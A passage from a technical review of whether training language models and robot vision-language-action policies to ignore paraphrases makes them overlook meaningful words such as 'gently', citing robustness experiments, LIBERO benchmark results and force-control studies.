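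It also leaves open whether the synonyms caused the damage. SAFER drew them from GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such replacements can change the meaning, as when "the whole race of human kind" becomes "the whole competition of human kind". Antonyms such as "increase" and "decrease" can also lie close together, because people use them in much the same sentences. If substitutions like these got into the training, some of the damage came from false paraphrases, like the swapped adverbs in the grip example. The rest would come from models generalizing too broadly from correct ones. Developers could fix only the first problem by using better paraphrases.

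### When the permitted change is too large

Chen and colleagues explain their result with an idea from image recognition. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers trained to ignore any change to an image smaller than a set size. If a change that small would make a person put the image in a different class, a classifier that ignores it must get the changed image wrong.

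A smaller radius doesn't solve the problem if the measure of size doesn't match meaning well. Some harmless changes are then larger than some important ones, so a radius small enough to exclude the important changes leaves the model oversensitive to the harmless ones. This happens with instructions if we measure change by counting words. "The stove is still off" shares few words with "turn on the stove" but is the same request, while "gently turn on the stove" adds one word and is a different request. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a measure without this flaw is as hard as the classification task itself, since anyone with such a measure could classify each image perfectly by finding its nearest labeled neighbor.

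Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on handwritten digits. One published classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct answer for 87 percent of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used an algorithm to alter 100 images within that limit and asked people what digits they now saw. The classifier kept the original label for 96 percent of the images but agreed with the people on only 63 percent. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12 percent. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but some of the changes it covered turned one digit into another.

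Another of their results is more relevant to correct paraphrases. The researchers trained classifiers with different radii and found that those with larger radii missed real changes of digit more often. Even classifiers trained with radii below 0.1 missed more of these changes than one with no such training. A model trained to ignore changes of up to 0.2 was also worse at detecting changes of digit at 0.3 and above, although its useful robustness would not be expected to extend that far. So a model can end up ignoring larger changes than it was trained to ignore.

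Such a model can still do well in training because the data contain few of the images that would reveal its mistakes. For example, the number of bright pixels is a good clue to the digit 8 in this dataset, though people would not define an 8 that way. The clue remains useful under large changes in brightness, so robustness training favors it. Robot data without paired gentle and ordinary demonstrations have a similar gap.

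Training on truly harmless changes reduced the problem. When Tramèr and colleagues also shifted and rotated the digits slightly during training, the models agreed with people more often, though those trained with a large radius still did worse than an undefended model.

### How far invariance spreads

The digit experiments concern larger and smaller changes of one kind. A robot trained on polite rewordings would ignore "gently" only if its invariance to those rewordings extended to a different kind of change. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, measured how often this happens with images. They trained each model to recognize objects under one of 18 transformations, such as rotation, blurring or a change of hue, and then measured its sensitivity to all 18. Their score is the distance between the model's internal representations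 of two images that differ only in the transformation, divided by the average distance between the representations of any two images, so zero means complete invariance.

The average score was 0.14 for the transformation a model had trained on and 0.40 for the others. Models trained without any transformations scored 0.39, so on average the invariance did not extend to other transformations. Speicher and colleagues call the exceptions "spillovers". Training on rotation or shear also made models less sensitive to flips, but training on flips did not make them less sensitive to rotation or shear. Training on either hue or grayscale made models less sensitive to the other.

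The transformations in these exceptions resemble each other, at least to a person. Whether a language model treats "please" and "gently" as similar is an open question. Both are optional words that people add to a complete command, which is some reason for concern, but their meanings are very different.

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the problem of inserted adverbs. Speicher and colleagues took photographs from ten categories and pasted a small, unrelated object onto each at random. They trained one model to classify these photographs, a task for which the objects were irrelevant, and another to classify the photographs without the objects. They then froze both models except for the last layer, which they retrained to name the pasted object. The model first trained without the objects reached 56 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the model that had learned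 to ignore them and 10 percent for guessing.

Training on a feature that varies without affecting the correct answer can therefore leave a model worse at recognizing that feature than if it had never seen it. This supports the distinction between a robot whose training data never include "gently" and one whose data pair the word with ordinary movements. In follow-up tests, object recognition dropped quickly even when only a fraction of the training images contained the irrelevant objects. It improved steadily as the researchers made the objects more predictive of the photograph's category. These were small image models, and retraining all their layers with enough data could restore much of the lost recognition ability.

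### Training on both kinds of edit

If a model learns only from changes it should ignore, an obvious remedy is to add changes it should notice. Chen and colleagues do this with a contrastive loss. For each sentence *x* they generate a synonym version, x_syn, and an antonym version, x_ant. Training then pulls the representation of the synonym version toward the original and pushes the antonym version away:

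L = L_task + λ · max(0, d(x, x_syn) + m − d(x, x_ant))

Here *d* is the distance between two representations, from 0 to 1, λ is the weight of the new term and *m* is a margin. The researchers got the best results with *m* near 1. When *m* is exactly 1, the penalty is zero only if the synonym version has the same representation as the original and the antonym version is as far away as possible. If the distances are 0.1 and 0.3, for example, the penalty is 0.1 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.8, of which 0.7 is because the antonym version is too close.

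On the inference task, this cut the success rate of antonym attacks from 57 to 34 percent on BERT and from 56 to 33 percent on RoBERTa. On the Quora task, the rate fell from 45 to 16 percent on BERT and from 41 to 13 percent on RoBERTa. Accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of ordinary training. Synonym attacks also succeeded less often, but the improvement was much smaller than with SAFER. For RoBERTa on the inference task, their success rate fell from 31 to 28 percent, while under SAFER it was 10 percent. The models had trained on the same type of antonym replacement that the test used, so the results don't show that they became better at detecting changes of meaning in general.

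In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) trained dialogue models on both kinds of edit. The models answer technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system. The training included edits that should not change the reply, such as paraphrases, grammar errors and dropped function words, and edits that should, such as adding "not" or changing "install" to "uninstall". The antonym edits included adverbs, but the paper does not report results for them separately from verbs and adjectives.

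Before the extra training, reversing the meaning had no significant effect on how well the models' replies matched the reference reply to the original message. One model scored 5.94 for naming the right technical actions after normal messages and 6.06 after negated ones. For edits that should change the reply, Niu and Bansal added this penalty:

max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s))

The penalty depends on how likely the reference reply *t* is after the original message *s* compared with the altered message *a*. With a margin of M = 0.1, it is zero once *t* is about 1.1 times as likely after *s* as after *a*. Training on negations lowered the score on negated messages to 5.01, as intended, and left the score on normal messages at 6.07.

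Niu and Bansal trained separate models for the two kinds of change, so they did not measure whether paraphrase training made a model less sensitive to negation. However, they excluded "not" when they randomly deleted common words, and a developer could protect "gently" in the same way.

Both remedies teach a model that an edit matters but not how to respond to it. The dialogue penalty makes the old reply less likely after "uninstall" but provides no correct reply. A similar penalty could make a robot grip the bottle differently for "gently pick up the bottle" than for "pick up the bottle", but a harder grip would satisfy the penalty as well as a softer one. To learn to grip more softly, the robot needs a gentle demonstration or some other signal that rewards less force.

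### Newer language models

No one appears to have repeated the SAFER comparison on language models from 2025 or 2026, but recent tests show that language models still miss small changes of meaning. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six leading models 50 programming problems with key words reversed, for example "max" changed to "min". Only 54 percent of the resulting programs failed the tests for the original problem, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had adapted to the change. That figure may overstate how often the models adapted, since a program can also fail because of an ordinary bug.

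Replacing a descriptive function name with a neutral one raised the figure to about 66 percent. The models had probably recognized a familiar problem from its name and reproduced the usual solution, as a robot can identify its task from the scene and ignore the instruction. Versions of the models with extended reasoning did no better.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found similar trouble with negation. It tested open and proprietary models on pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation. Among questions a model first answered correctly, negation changed the answer in 28.9 to 62.6 percent of cases, depending on the model. Neither test compares models trained for invariance with models that weren't, so the cause could be memorized answers, general weakness with negation or something else.

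Other work addresses the opposite fault, in which models answer paraphrases of the same question differently. *RoParQ* (2025) fine-tunes models to answer paraphrased questions alike and raises Llama-3.1-8B from 2.186 to 2.629 on its own consistency measure. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains a model toward the majority answer it gives across different wordings, which improved both agreement and average performance on 11 datasets. However, if most of the wordings had lost the word "carefully", this training would pull the model's answer to a wording that kept the word toward its answers to the others. Agreement would go up, which would look like progress if consistency were the only measure.

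A model can be robust to paraphrases and still detect changes of meaning. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that score how well a caption fits an image. Several models in the CLIP family gave stable scores to paraphrases and clearly different scores to captions with a changed meaning, while models in the SigLIP family did worse on both counts. The two families differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how more paraphrase training would affect any one model.

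### From antonyms to manner words

Replacing a word with its antonym is a cruder change than adding a manner word. It usually reverses the right answer, so a classifier either changes its answer or gets it wrong. "Gently" changes how much force a robot should use, and the robot may reduce its force too little without ignoring the word altogether.

The training data differ too, which could make robots more vulnerable. Inference data include many pairs of contradictory sentences, so training penalizes a classifier that ignores opposites. Training penalizes a robot little or not at all for ignoring "gently" if its demonstrations never vary in manner. But VLAs start from models that are much larger than BERT and were trained on far more text, so they may be less likely to lose the meaning of "gently". The experiments with classifiers can't show which of these differences matters more.

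Manner words are also usually added to an instruction, whereas the antonym attack replaces an existing word. Chen and colleagues did test additions, inserting toxic words into online comments to see whether a toxicity classifier would still let them pass. The attack succeeded almost every time, which left little room for robustness training to make things worse, so they omitted the task from their main results. The same could happen with robots. If a policy grips a bottle equally hard with and without "gently" before any paraphrase training, a comparison will show no harm from that training, however careless the paraphrases. A fair test has to start with a policy that obeys the word at least some of the time.

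## Do robots trained on paraphrases still read their instructions?

OpenVLA still used its instructions to choose a task after Li and colleagues trained it on paraphrases. The training removed almost all of the harm that rewording had done, and the researchers confirmed that the policy had not become robust simply by ignoring language. But they checked only which task the robot performed, not how gently or quickly it performed it. Results from other robots are less consistent, and in one recent system the controller can't respond to a manner word unless an earlier stage passes it on.

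### Training OpenVLA on 210 phrasings

In LIBERO's Spatial suite, the robot must pick up one of two black bowls and put it on a plate. The ten instructions differ only in how they identify the bowl, for example as the one "next to the ramekin" or "on the stove". Li and colleagues had a language model write 21 training paraphrases of each instruction. Some paraphrases replaced a few words. Others restructured the sentence, including one that begins "between the plate and the ramekin there is a black bowl".

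Before any further training, OpenVLA's predictions depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. With an original instruction, its average loss on the recorded actions was 0.0002, which corresponds to a probability of 99.98 percent for each correct action token. With a paraphrase and the same image, the loss was 2.68, or a probability of about 7 percent.

The researchers then trained the policy for another 2,000 steps on its original 432 demonstrations, replacing the instruction in every example with a random paraphrase and keeping the recorded action. They used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's existing weights and trains a small set of added ones. They trained a matched control on the ten original sentences instead. Each model made 250 attempts per condition, always from the same starting positions. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

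| Model | Original instructions | Paraphrases from the training pool | Withheld phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA before further training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Control, trained on original instructions | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

Before paraphrase training, the policy scored 38.0 points lower on paraphrased instructions than on the originals. After it, the policy scored 2.0 points higher on the paraphrases, which is well within the noise. The control still scored 32.0 points lower on paraphrases, so extra training alone accounts for little of the improvement. A second pair of models, trained with a different random seed, gave almost the same result. Its paraphrase-trained model scored 2.0 points lower on paraphrases, and its control scored 36.8 points lower.

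The paraphrase-trained policy beat the control by 27.2 points on the withheld phrasings, which neither model had seen. These phrasings were more conversational and often had polite or rambling openings. They were an easier test than the training paraphrases, since the untouched policy lost only 28.0 points on them. A language model wrote them too, so real users' instructions might be harder to follow.

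The policy also became less sensitive to typing errors and odd capitalization, which it had never seen in training. These had lowered the untouched policy's performance by 28.8 points, but now lowered it by only 6.8. This resembles the spillovers that Speicher and colleagues found in image models, although some of the misspelled sentences were also reworded, so some of the gain may not be spillover. The extra invariance was useful here, but the same kind of generalization could make a policy less sensitive to manner words that matter.

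Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Goal suite, where the robot can't infer the task from the scene. Paraphrase training reduced the drop caused by rewording from 36.8 points to 4.0, while the control dropped 43.6 points. They also trained OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger variant that predicts several actions at once. Its drop on the Goal suite went from 10.4 points to zero, compared with 10.0 for its control.

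### The wrong-instruction probe

A policy that chose its task from the camera image alone would also be perfectly robust to paraphrase. To rule this out, Li and colleagues ran the wrong-instruction probe, in which the policy receives another task's instruction and success still means completing the original task. They summarize the result as a language share:

language share = (success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

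On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA succeeded in 2.4 percent of attempts when given the wrong instruction before paraphrase training, and in 2.8 percent afterward. Its language share was 97 percent both times. On the Goal suite, success with the wrong instruction stayed at zero. So the policy had not become robust by relying on the scene instead of the instruction.

The same probe showed that other policies rely heavily on the scene, which makes the OpenVLA result more convincing. Each cell below gives the success rate with the right instruction and then with the wrong one, for policies that Li and colleagues had not trained further.

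| LIBERO suite | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.6 / 2.4 | 96.8 / 74.4 | 98.8 / 72.4 |
| Object | 87.6 / 1.2 | 98.0 / 96.4 | 98.0 / 32.0 |
| Goal | 76.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 97.2 / 0.0 |
| Long | 55.0 / 0.0 | 95.0 / 87.0 | 95.0 / 58.0 |

On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT fetched the item that belonged to the scene 96.4 percent of the time when told to fetch something else. Rewording the instruction there cost it only 1.6 points, which would look like an excellent grasp of language if nobody had run the probe. On the Goal suite, where it had to use the instruction, rewording cost it 10.4 points. (The Long results are harder to interpret, because each wrong instruction asks for something the scene doesn't contain.)

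A low score under the wrong instruction shows that the instruction affected the outcome, but not that the robot carried out the other task, since it may have hesitated or wandered off. Li and colleagues also compared the policy with an earlier version of itself on the Spatial probe, rather than with the matched control. Success rates were so close to zero that neither point casts much doubt on the conclusion that the policy still used language.

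The conclusion is narrow, though. Choosing among ten equally likely tasks takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A policy could keep only those 3.3 bits from each instruction and do just as well on the probe and every paraphrase test, since LIBERO does not score manner. The experiment also taught the policy nothing about manner, because none of the original instructions contains a manner word and the rules for the paraphrases barred additions about speed or gentleness.

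One result does hint at some loss of finer distinctions. A member of the team judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases used in testing changed the task. On the Spatial suite, the control lost 40.2 points on these altered tasks and 25.9 on the true paraphrases, a gap of 14.3 points. The paraphrase-trained policy lost 1.9 points on the altered tasks and gained 4.9 on the true paraphrases, a gap of only 6.8. Over-invariance would produce this smaller gap, and it could have arisen because the training pool paired the task-changing paraphrases with the original movements. But the labels come from one person and may be too strict, and Li and colleagues regard the question as open.

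### When the scene gives the task away

Other research has found that VLAs can ignore language even without paraphrase training. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, two extensions of LIBERO, test how policies handle altered scenes and instructions. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) reports that neither paraphrases nor nonsense instructions reduced accuracy in LIBERO-PRO, because the policy repeated the same memorized movement whatever the text. LIBERO-Plus tested ten VLAs and found that changing the instruction lowered their scores by 14 to 50 points. It also tested blank instructions and concluded that fine-tuned VLAs "degenerate into vision-action models".

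Li and colleagues object that a blank prompt is unlike anything in the training data, so a policy might fall back on some default behavior when given one, yet still use real instructions. Based on their own figures, the conclusion from LIBERO-Plus seems to hold for some combinations of policy and suite but not others. OpenVLA-OFT ignored the instruction almost completely on the Object suite but depended on it completely on the Goal suite.

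The likely cause, which Lian and colleagues identify in *LangForce*, is that the training images reveal the task. On a benchmark outside LIBERO, their policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 percent of attempts, compared with 47.8 percent for one that received them.

Hou and Zhao (2026) tested this in *LangGap* by asking a robot to do something new in a familiar scene. If the original task was to put a bowl on a plate, they might ask the robot to put it on the stove instead. They scored the robot on the new task. The model π0.5 succeeded in 93.8 percent of attempts on 40 original LIBERO tasks and 21.4 percent on 59 new ones. The model succeeded 29.3 percent of the time when the new task required a different object, but failed all 260 attempts when the task required a different destination.

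These failures may have occurred because the policy ignored the new instruction, or because it registered the change but lacked the skill to carry it out. The wrong-instruction probe helps separate these explanations. On the Spatial suite, π0.5 completed the original task in 72.4 percent of attempts when told to do another, so it probably ignored much of what Hou and Zhao asked there. On the Goal suite, it never completed the original task under a wrong instruction, so there it more likely lacked the skill.

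Training on the new tasks helped, but it helped less as the dataset grew. Demonstrations of a single new task raised success on it from 3.75 to 90 percent. Training on five new tasks and one original raised average success on the new ones from zero to 28 percent. When Hou and Zhao mixed the same five new tasks with all 40 originals, average success on the new tasks reached only 4 percent. They used the same number of training steps for both mixtures, so the policy saw each new demonstration less often in the larger one.

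This matters for manner because the obvious way to teach "gently" is to record gentle and ordinary versions of the same task. A few such pairs might work well in a small dataset but have hardly any effect in a large one. Hou and Zhao found that even a change of destination, which is much more visible than a softer grip, was hard to teach with a large dataset, though they didn't test manner words.

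### Policies that stayed sensitive to wording

Paraphrase training has not always worked as well as it did in the OpenVLA experiment. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 on BridgeV2, the real-robot dataset described earlier, once with its usual instructions and once with paraphrases added. They tested both versions in simulation on instructions that used a less common verb, described an object instead of naming it, or added a negation about an irrelevant object. The table gives success rates before and after each change.

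| Change to the instruction | π0 without paraphrase training | π0 with paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|
| Less common verb | 47.6 → 38.5 | 56.6 → 45.1 |
| Object described, not named | 59.8 → 43.1 | 70.5 → 41.3 |
| Negation added | 46.5 → 22.2 | 55.2 → 33.0 |

The version trained on paraphrases did better on the unaltered instructions in every row, and also after the verb was changed or a negation added. But it was no less sensitive to wording. Changing the verb lowered its score by 11.5 points, compared with 9.0 for the other version, and describing the object lowered it by 29.2 points, compared with 16.7. This compares only two trained models, so some of the difference may be chance.

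The negation row isn't good evidence that paraphrase training preserves attention to small, important words. If the instruction is to move the carrot and not some other object, a policy that ignored the negated phrase would still succeed.

Fang and colleagues also recorded how often the gripper came close to the correct object, even if the attempt then failed. After the verb change, this rate fell from 99.0 to 88.9 percent for the version trained without paraphrases, but stayed at 98.6 percent for the version trained with them. Paraphrase training had therefore fixed the choice of object, but the robot still completed the task less often. The new verb was somehow disrupting the movement after the robot had picked the right target.

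If adding "gently" to an instruction changes how a robot moves, the word may simply have disturbed the policy. To test whether the robot follows manner words, the experimenter has to check that it became gentler and that an irrelevant word of similar length doesn't have the same effect.

Watts and Cui studied the paraphrase-trained π0 from Fang and colleagues in more detail. They estimate that the paraphrases improved its success rate on naturally worded requests by 20 percent in relative terms, or only a few percentage points, since it succeeded on about a quarter of them. Single words still had large effects. The policy succeeded 69 percent of the time when told that the "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" and 8 percent when the color was left out. On another task, adding "purple" lowered success by 30 points. Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised success by 44 points.

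The researchers searched for these extreme cases, with 72 attempts per phrase and no correction for the number of comparisons, so they are weak evidence about the average paraphrase. But they show that a policy can be highly sensitive to a word without responding to its meaning, since the color of an eggplant should not matter when there is only one eggplant.

Paraphrase training may have worked so much better for OpenVLA because the tests were different. Li and colleagues tested rewordings of the same ten tasks they had trained on, with 21 training phrasings for each. Fang and colleagues, like Watts and Cui, tested many tasks with objects or combinations that the fine-tuning data did not include. Paraphrases of known tasks may teach a policy to match sentences to movements it has already learned, without teaching it to interpret new instructions in general. If so, learning that "softly"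 and "gently" are equivalent on one task might not help on the next.

Watts and Cui reduced the remaining sensitivity without retraining. They measured which phrasings worked best, had a language model turn the results into 10 to 20 rules, and used another model to rewrite each request under those rules before the robot started. This produced a relative improvement in success of 16 to 27 percent on naturally worded or deliberately convoluted requests. The rules favor plain wording, such as "plate" over "dish". Such a rewriter could also drop an unfamiliar "gently" before the policy receives it, so the robot would ignore the word for a reason unrelated to its own training.

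### A controller that never receives the words

In CoBoVLA, Arora and colleagues build this kind of filter into the robot. A text encoder, the only component that receives the instruction, converts it into a step code of six numbers, each from 0 to 31. A planner combines the step code with the camera images and the position of the arm, and predicts the next few segments of movement, such as reaching forward or closing the gripper. These segments have their own codes, and a third component, the actor, turns them into motor commands.

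The codes for LIBERO's Goal suite are fairly easy to read. "Put the bowl on top of the cabinet" becomes 16 16 16 27 16 16, and the same instruction for the wine bottle becomes 16 16 16 17 16 16. The fourth number identifies the object, and the other five identify the goal.

Arora and colleagues trained the encoder on 27,222 paraphrases of 231 instructions. They first trained it to produce codes for one wording that could be used to predict the codes for another wording of the same instruction and that contained enough information to reconstruct it. They then trained a smaller encoder, which the finished robot uses, to give every paraphrase the code of its original instruction. This is the limiting case of paraphrase training, because the rest of the robot receives the same input for all sentences that share a code.

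The design is very robust to rewording. CoBoVLA's success rate was 91.4 percent on the standard instructions and 81.1 percent on LIBERO-Para, none of whose paraphrases appeared in its training data. The researchers also fine-tuned another small model, SmolVLA, on the same training paraphrases. Its success rate on 200 LIBERO-Para instructions rose from 8 to 36.5 percent, while CoBoVLA reached 78.5 percent on the same 200. SmolVLA's success rate on standard instructions fell from 83 to 67 percent after fine-tuning, but the paraphrases may not have caused the drop, because there was no control fine-tuned on the original sentences.

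The robot's behavior followed the codes closely. The encoder produced the expected code for 84.5 percent of the LIBERO-Para instructions, and in those cases the robot succeeded 91.0 percent of the time. In 181 cases the encoder produced the code for a different task, and the robot failed every time, usually because it attempted that other task. For example, the encoder gave "gently put the vessel on top of the sideboard" the code for putting the bowl on the plate. The unfamiliar word "sideboard" probably caused the error, because 32 of 34 paraphrases that used it for the cabinet in this task led to the same mistake.

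Arora and colleagues did not measure manner, but their results come close to testing it. For all 100 LIBERO-Para sentences in the category that includes "Carefully turn on the stove", the encoder produced the same codes as for the plain instructions. The planner and actor therefore received no trace of the added word, so its average effect on the robot's movement over many attempts must be zero. The robot succeeded in 93 of the attempts with these sentences.

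This is the clearest case so far of a paraphrase-trained robot that cannot obey manner words, at least in those sentences. It doesn't show that the paraphrases caused the problem, since a robot trained on the same Goal demonstrations without paraphrases might also have ignored "carefully". But CoBoVLA's encoder removes the word before it reaches the part of the model that chooses the action. In an ordinary VLA, the word does reach that part, where the model could use what it learned from earlier text and images to act on it.

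Arora and colleagues also built a version that passes the encoder's output to the planner without first rounding it to the nearest code. The unrounded output could carry a slight difference between "turn on the stove" and "carefully turn on the stove". This version had a 65.5 percent success rate on the 200 paraphrases, compared with 77 percent for a planner trained the same way on the rounded codes. Rounding apparently helps by removing small variations in the encoder's output, but it will also remove the effect of a manner word that changes the output only slightly. Each success rate comes from one training run.

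The codes have room to represent manner. Six numbers with 32 possible values each allow more than a billion combinations (32⁶), and the ten Goal tasks use ten of them. Arora and colleagues have extended the encoder to distinguish the order of two tasks in one sentence. They trained it on sentences such as "before you B, A", and the robot completed both tasks in 48.8 percent of 160 attempts. It needed no demonstrations of two tasks in sequence because it had already learned each movement. Gentleness would take more work, since the planner and actor would also need demonstrations of gentle movement to learn what the new code should change.

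## Do robots follow words about force, speed and care?

Robots can learn to grip more softly when an instruction includes "gently", and two research teams have measured the difference in newtons. Both teams trained on recordings in which the force changed along with the words. Ordinary robot data seldom include such recordings, and policies trained on them make poor use of any advice about how to move, even without deliberate training on paraphrases. So a robot may ignore "gently" because its training data gave it no chance to learn the word.

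### Advice about how to move

In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) divide instructions into what to do ("put the carrot on the plate") and how to do it ("grasp the carrot by its green end"). The second category is broader than manner constraints, because it also includes the path to take, the part of an object to hold and facts about the scene. The experiments deal mostly with directions and positions, not force or speed.

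The researchers ran five published VLAs on four tasks in SIMPLER, a simulated benchmark, and reran each failed attempt from the same starting position in three ways. A retry kept the instruction and changed only the random seed, the number that sets the randomness in the policy's movements. A correction kept the seed and added a sentence or two of advice about that failure. An inverted correction added the opposite advice. For example, one correction was to move the gripper further right and line it up with a spoon's handle before closing it. The inverted version was to move it left and line it up with the spoon's bowl after opening it.

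The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the advice from a video of each failure. The researchers checked 50 of the videos and judged that Gemini had identified the real cause in 44.

A policy that follows the advice should recover most often when given a correction and least often when given an inverted correction. The table shows the percentage of failed attempts that succeeded with each kind of rerun.

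| Model | Failures | Retry | Correction | Inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 133 | 36.1 | 17.3 | 11.3 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 115 | 26.1 | 13.0 | 18.3 |
| QwenGR00T | 142 | 22.5 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Three general models together | 390 | 28.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| InstructVLA | 210 | 11.9 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| LangForce | 84 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Two instruction-following models together | 294 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

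Every model did better when it tried again without advice than with it. No model did clearly better with good advice than with the opposite advice. The last two models come from projects that aimed to strengthen instruction following, but they did no better than the others. Good advice turned about twice as many of their failures into successes as the opposite advice did, but the counts were only roughly 20 and 10 attempts.

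The retries used a new seed and the corrections did not, which could have favored the retries, so Park and colleagues repeated the corrections with the new seed. Over all five models, corrections then rescued 10.8 percent of failures and inverted corrections rescued 10.5 percent, still about half the 20.9 percent for retries.

Another test added a sentence that gave no advice and just asked the robot to follow the instruction and make sure to succeed. With the original seed, this rescued 19.7 percent of failures, almost as many as a retry. So corrections did not do badly because of the instruction's extra length.

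The added sentences changed the robot's movements, but seldom as instructed. This is not over-invariance, since a policy that ignored the added sentence should have repeated its failure from the same seed and starting position. The empty sentence seems to have acted like a random retry, and the advice like a retry with a lower chance of success, perhaps because phrases about aligning the gripper hardly ever appear in the instructions these models trained on.

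Advice during the attempt was no more useful. Park and colleagues added a second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which watched the robot and could comment every eight steps. When it commented only after detecting a problem, the three general models' average success rate fell from 69.4 to 68.2 percent. When it described the next movement every time, their average fell to 56.5 percent. Constant advice lowered the two instruction-following models' success rate from 62.8 to 45.8 percent.

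Park and colleagues measured attention, the weight a network gives to each word as it processes the input. π0 and LangForce gave the words in the advice about as much attention as the words in the task instruction, so the models did not simply overlook the advice.

### Is robustness the obstacle, or the data?

InstructVLA preserves the general image and language abilities of the model it is built on. LangForce, from Lian and colleagues, is trained to choose its task from the instruction instead of the scene. In these two models, making the robot reliable about its task seems to do nothing for its response to manner. The comparison can't support the stronger claim that task robustness interferes with following manner, because the five models differ in many respects. It also doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrase training.

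Park and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the training data. The instruction stays "put the carrot on the plate" while the arm reaches down, closes, lifts and moves sideways, so a model never has to learn how "left" or "lower" should change its movements.

They tested this by changing only the text. An existing set of annotations for BridgeData V2 labels each moment of a recording with a subtask and a simple motion, such as moving left or closing the gripper. GPT-5.4-mini turned these labels into one sentence for each segment of a recording, 272,662 sentences in all. The researchers added the sentences to the original instructions and trained all five model designs on them. For each design they also trained a control with the same recipe and the original instructions alone. (The controls were not perfectly matched, because the researchers kept the best checkpoint from each run,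 and these had sometimes trained for different numbers of steps.)

The test of whether the models now followed directions compared the arm's path under a correction with its path under the inverted correction. If the correction is to move left and the inverted one is to move right, the first path should lie further left. A policy that ignores the words would pass this test about half the time.

| Model design | Control | Trained with a sentence per segment |
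|---|---|---|
| π0 | 52.9 | 89.3 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| QwenGR00T | 50.9 | 88.1 |
| InstructVLA | 62.0 | 80.2 |
| LangForce | 47.4 | 77.7 |
| All five | 52.7 | 84.4 |

The published models scored 53.5 percent, so they were close to guessing too. The changes in movement were also larger after the new training. The two paths differed by a median of 1.74 cm in the requested direction, compared with 0.15 cm for the controls.

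Missing data therefore explains the results of the two instruction-following models better than their design does. If their design had prevented them from using instructions about manner, new text should not have helped them much, but it raised LangForce by 30 points and InstructVLA by 18. They did gain less than the other three models, which could reflect a small drawback of their design or just a difference between architectures.

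Following directions did not make the robots much better at their tasks. Corrections turned 12.1 percent of failures into successes, compared with 5.9 percent for the controls, but retries still did better, at 14.4 percent. Constant live advice lowered success by 2.0 points, compared with 13.1 points for the controls.

### Tasks that depend on the how-instruction

Most SIMPLER tasks don't require advice, so success is a poor measure of whether a robot follows it. Park and colleagues therefore built SIMPLER-IN, which has three tasks that require information given only in the instruction.

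- In the path task, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction tells the robot which side is open.
- In the grasp task, the instruction names the end of the carrot to hold, green or orange.
- In the placement task, it names the half of a towel, near or far, on which to put a spoon.

No model followed the path instruction. The models trained on segment sentences got the carrot onto the plate in 20.8 percent of attempts, but the gripper passed over the barrier every time. They held the correct end in 35.3 percent of their successful grasps and chose the correct half in 44.4 percent of their successful placements. Guessing would give 50 percent. The controls, at 46.7 and 46.4 percent, also did no better than guessing. Each model made only 24 attempts per task, so the differences between these figures mean little.

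The new training sentences probably explain the failure. Of these sentences, 83.5 percent mention a direction of motion, only 0.24 percent mention the near or far part of something, and about one in 25,000 identifies part of an object by its color. The models learned the kind of instruction about how to act that the data contained and did not extend it to other kinds.

None of the three tasks involves force, speed or care, and the new training could hardly have taught such words. The prompt instructed GPT-5.4-mini not to mention gentleness unless the annotations did. This sensibly kept false manner words out of the data, but it also means the experiment doesn't show whether training on one sentence per segment could teach a robot to be gentle.

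Direction is also an easier case than gentleness. Every recording already contained movements up, down and sideways, and lacked only text describing them. If an operator gripped every object much the same way, no relabeling could produce an example of a gentle grip. The experiments on force words had to supply the varied forces as well as the words. All of this evidence comes from one type of robot arm in one simulator, trained on one dataset.

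### Force words learned on a USB plug

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile-VLA*, taught a real robot to unplug a USB connector and plug it in again "softly" or "hard". They recorded 100 demonstrations of each. The demonstrator held the gripper, so they could feel how hard they were pushing while touch sensors on its fingers recorded the force.

The model is based on π0, with touch added to its inputs and force added to its outputs. At each step it predicts a target position and a target force. A controller then compares the target force with the measured force and shifts the commanded position to close the gap:

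commanded position = target position + K · (target force − measured force)

The gain *K* sets how far the arm moves for each newton of error, and the controller makes no correction when the error is small. With this controller, a word like "softly" can directly affect the robot's behavior, because the model can lower the target force without changing the arm's path.

The researchers also recorded 100 demonstrations of a similar task with a power charger, but without force words. They then asked the robot to do the charger task "softly" and "hard", to see whether it would apply what it had learned from the USB plug. The table gives the force in newtons for their model and two versions of π0 without the additions for touch and force.

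| Task | Word | Tactile-VLA | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB | "softly" (in training) | 0.51 | 2.41 | 2.61 |
| USB | "hard" (in training) | 2.57 | 2.68 | 2.33 |
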